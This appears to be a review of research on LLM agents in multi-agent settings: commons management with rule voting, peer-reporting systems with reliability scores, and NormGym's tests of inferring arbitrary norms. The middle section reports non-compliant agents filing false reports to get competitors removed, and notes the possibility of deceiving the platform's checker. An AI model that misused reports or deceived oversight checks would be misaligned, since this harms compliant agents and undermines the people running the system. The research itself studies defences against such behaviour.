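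In every round, each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and may punish another agent. It then revises its personal strategy, proposes a rule and votes on the proposals. The winning rule appears in everyone's next prompt. A punished agent loses points and, according to the prompt, so does the punisher. However, the paper's list of parameters sets the punisher's loss at zero, which would remove the main reason for second-order free-riding.

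Gupta and colleagues compared seven models in altruistic, selfish and mixed villages, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination. They made each villager altruistic or selfish with a single sentence in its first prompt, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruistic villager or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish one.

| Model | Survival in the harsh environment | Survival in the rich environment |
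|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Longer with an altruistic start | About 30 rounds with any start |
| GPT-4o | Longer with an altruistic start | About 30 rounds with any start |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer with an altruistic start | Close to the limit of 50 rounds, especially with a selfish start |
| Smaller models | Early collapse with any start | Often longer with a selfish start, as altruists sometimes starved |

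In the rich environment, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruists and egoists explained only 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model. In the harsh environment the differences between models were smaller, and only one pair differed significantly, so ranking the models there would mean little.

The choice of model thus mattered more than a sentence about selfishness in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap in the rich environment to a bias towards caution in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose villages settled at lower catches, and to more exploration by DeepSeek-R1. Their examples of community rules suggest that how quickly the villages lowered their effort targets also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1's village had cut the target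 to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's went to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only by round 30. DeepSeek-R1's village later added contributions to support its poorest members.

The team also tested the design with parts removed, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32b. Villages that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from others' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Learning from others without a vote raised this only to about 18 rounds, but voting alone raised it to 27, and to 38 in villages that began selfish. An agent that sees only who is doing well may copy a villager who is overfishing, whereas a common rule gives everyone the same target.

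The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's villages lasted about 17 rounds and those of the other two models about 32. Comparing villages with and without the vote gives better evidence of a group effect than survival times alone, because the models' training was the same in both cases. It does not rule out recall, since a model can propose a sensible rule based on what it has read about fisheries.

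### Peer reports that can remove an agent

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its success at the lake does not show that reasoning generally makes agents cooperative. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes an earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025), in which reasoning models cooperated less than other models in a public goods game where players could sanction each other. The two games have different incentives. A villager who helps to empty the lake may starve, whereas a player who keeps its contribution to a public good gains from doing so.

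Ye and Steinhardt assume that some agents will break the rules, and ask how other agents can report them. Their agents know the norms from the start. In one environment they advertise products on a social network and compete for users' votes, in another they are rival chatbots, and in the third they share a fishery. The norms come from real documents, such as advertising standards and a code of conduct for fishing.

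Any agent can report another, and an agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Half of the agents in each population are non-compliant. Some of these were fine-tuned on bad examples from unrelated fields, and others were prompted to win by any means or to misuse the reports.

In the simplest system, a single report is enough to remove an agent. Non-compliant agents misused this system against competitors, and with the fine-tuned agents it removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in two of the three environments. Unlike most selfish enforcers, an agent here gains whenever a competitor is removed, so agents file plenty of reports, but many are false.

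The remedy gives each agent a reliability score, which works like a reputation for honest reporting:

1. Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3.
2. When it reports another agent, the program adds its reliability to that agent's suspicion score.
3. Once the suspicion score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the suspect's recent actions, and the platform removes the suspect if it finds a clear violation.
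4. The program then updates the reliability of every agent that contributed a report, and sets the suspicion score back to zero.

An agent's reliability is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + F)

where v is the number of its reports that the check confirmed and F is a penalty for those it rejected. In the basic version, F is the number of rejected reports. In the escalating version, the first rejected report adds k to F, the second 2k, the third 3k and so on. The table uses k = 3.

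| An agent's record | Reliability, basic version | Reliability, escalating version |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false report | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 false reports | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5 valid reports and 1 false | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 10 valid reports and 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

In the basic version, an agent that files as many false reports as valid ones keeps a reliability of about one half, no matter how long it continues. In the escalating version, its reliability keeps falling because each new false report counts more than the last. An honest agent that makes one mistake loses only a little influence. The system never removes anyone for a false report.

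Ye and Steinhardt compared five systems in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of non-compliant agent. Their measure compares the share of violators that a system removes with the share of compliant agents it removes. A system that removes agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better.

| System | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
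| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
| Check every report first | 0.92 | 2.17 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove agents whose reports fail | 0.72 | 3.03 | 6.83 |
| Reliability scores, basic version | 1.25 | 2.58 | 7.65 |
| Reliability scores, escalating version | 1.77 | 2.76 | 4.47 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never did badly. Removing agents whose reports fail gives a higher average, because it works very well against agents that file many false reports. But it also removes honest agents that make a mistake, and in one setting it did worse than chance. An operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join has good reason to prefer the escalating version. In 8 of the 12 settings, the escalating version also needed less checking than the system that verifies every report.

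These scores measure how well a system sorts agents, so they are weak evidence about whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The system also depends on a central checker. Agents detect violations, as in peer enforcement, but the platform decides and imposes the sanction. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a sophisticated adversary could try to deceive the checker, but they did not test this.

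### Inferring an arbitrary norm

Researchers testing whether a language model can acquire a norm from a community need a norm that the model cannot have read about. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pointless rules for this purpose in *NormGym*. In one community everyone must leave by the left door, and in another agents may move only on even-numbered turns. Others require a zigzag queue, or reserve each seating area for agents with a certain shirt colour.

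A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a café. It has to reach a place such as the counter and then leave. The others follow fixed programs, and at least one of them ignores the norm. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that all the agents can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and after each step it writes down its current guess.

Its last guess then goes into the prompt for six tests, three in the same café and three in a different building. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means that the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. Task success counts only the goals, with half credit for reaching one.

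The reinforcement learners in the comparison are deep Q-learners. Li and colleagues trained a separate one for each norm, for a million steps, and tried two kinds of network. An agent earns 10 points for a goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. In another version they removed the penalties for violations and collisions.

| Agent | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new building | Task success, same café |
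|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Q-learner with penalties, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Q-learner with penalties, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Q-learner without penalties, simple network | 6.7% | 2.0% | 100.0% |
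| Q-learner without penalties, image network | 8.7% | 4.0% | 98.3% |

Four smaller language models achieved between 0 and 3.3 per cent joint success in the café. People reached 88 per cent, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks can be done rather than how well an average person does them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the rule, not following it. Simple imitation does not explain its successes. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight.

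Penalties made the Q-learners passive. They waited on about 55 per cent of the steps in the café tests, and in about a fifth of these tests they only waited. An agent that waits through a whole 200-step training episode loses 20 points, the same as for a single violation, so if it cannot tell what is forbidden, it does better by standing still than by breaking the rule repeatedly. A sanction can therefore teach an agent not to act at all if it cannot find the permitted alternative. These learners had far less practice than those of Köster and colleagues, so their failure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

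### Little use of what others do

The stronger language models improved their guesses quickly during the first 50 steps and hardly at all afterwards, even though they kept breaking the norm and being penalised. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent penalised, and barely at all after they saw others comply.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty. Every real violation is immediately marked with a visible cross, so a single unmarked move should have refuted the rule. The model dropped it only when it was penalised itself.

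The set-up may have added to this weakness. The written memory covers the last ten steps, including the other agents' positions, and up to five older violations, but the only penalties and violations it records are the newcomer's own. Another agent's red cross appears only in the current image. Recording everyone's penalties would allow a fairer test of whether models can learn from others, though the missing records would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ignored so many unpenalised moves.

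The models also guessed rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent, such as bans on entering certain areas, had no basis in the norm. The Bayesian learner of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tended to do this, but it made much better use of compliant behaviour.

NormGym tests only whether an agent can discover what a norm requires. The prompts tell the newcomer that a norm may apply, explain the red cross and, in the final tests, ask it to comply. The newcomer also never gains by breaking the norm, because one violation cancels the points for both goals. The results therefore cannot show whether a model would comply when it could gain from a violation.

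Li and colleagues tried to improve this ability by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. The most successful method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised joint success from 0 to 13.7 per cent.

The model learned the exercises much better than this suggests. When it was trained only on judging moves, its accuracy rose from 53 to 80 per cent, even for norms that were not in its training, but its joint success stayed at zero. After fine-tuning, the models still barely changed their guesses in response to what others did. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only this model, and a larger one might gain more.
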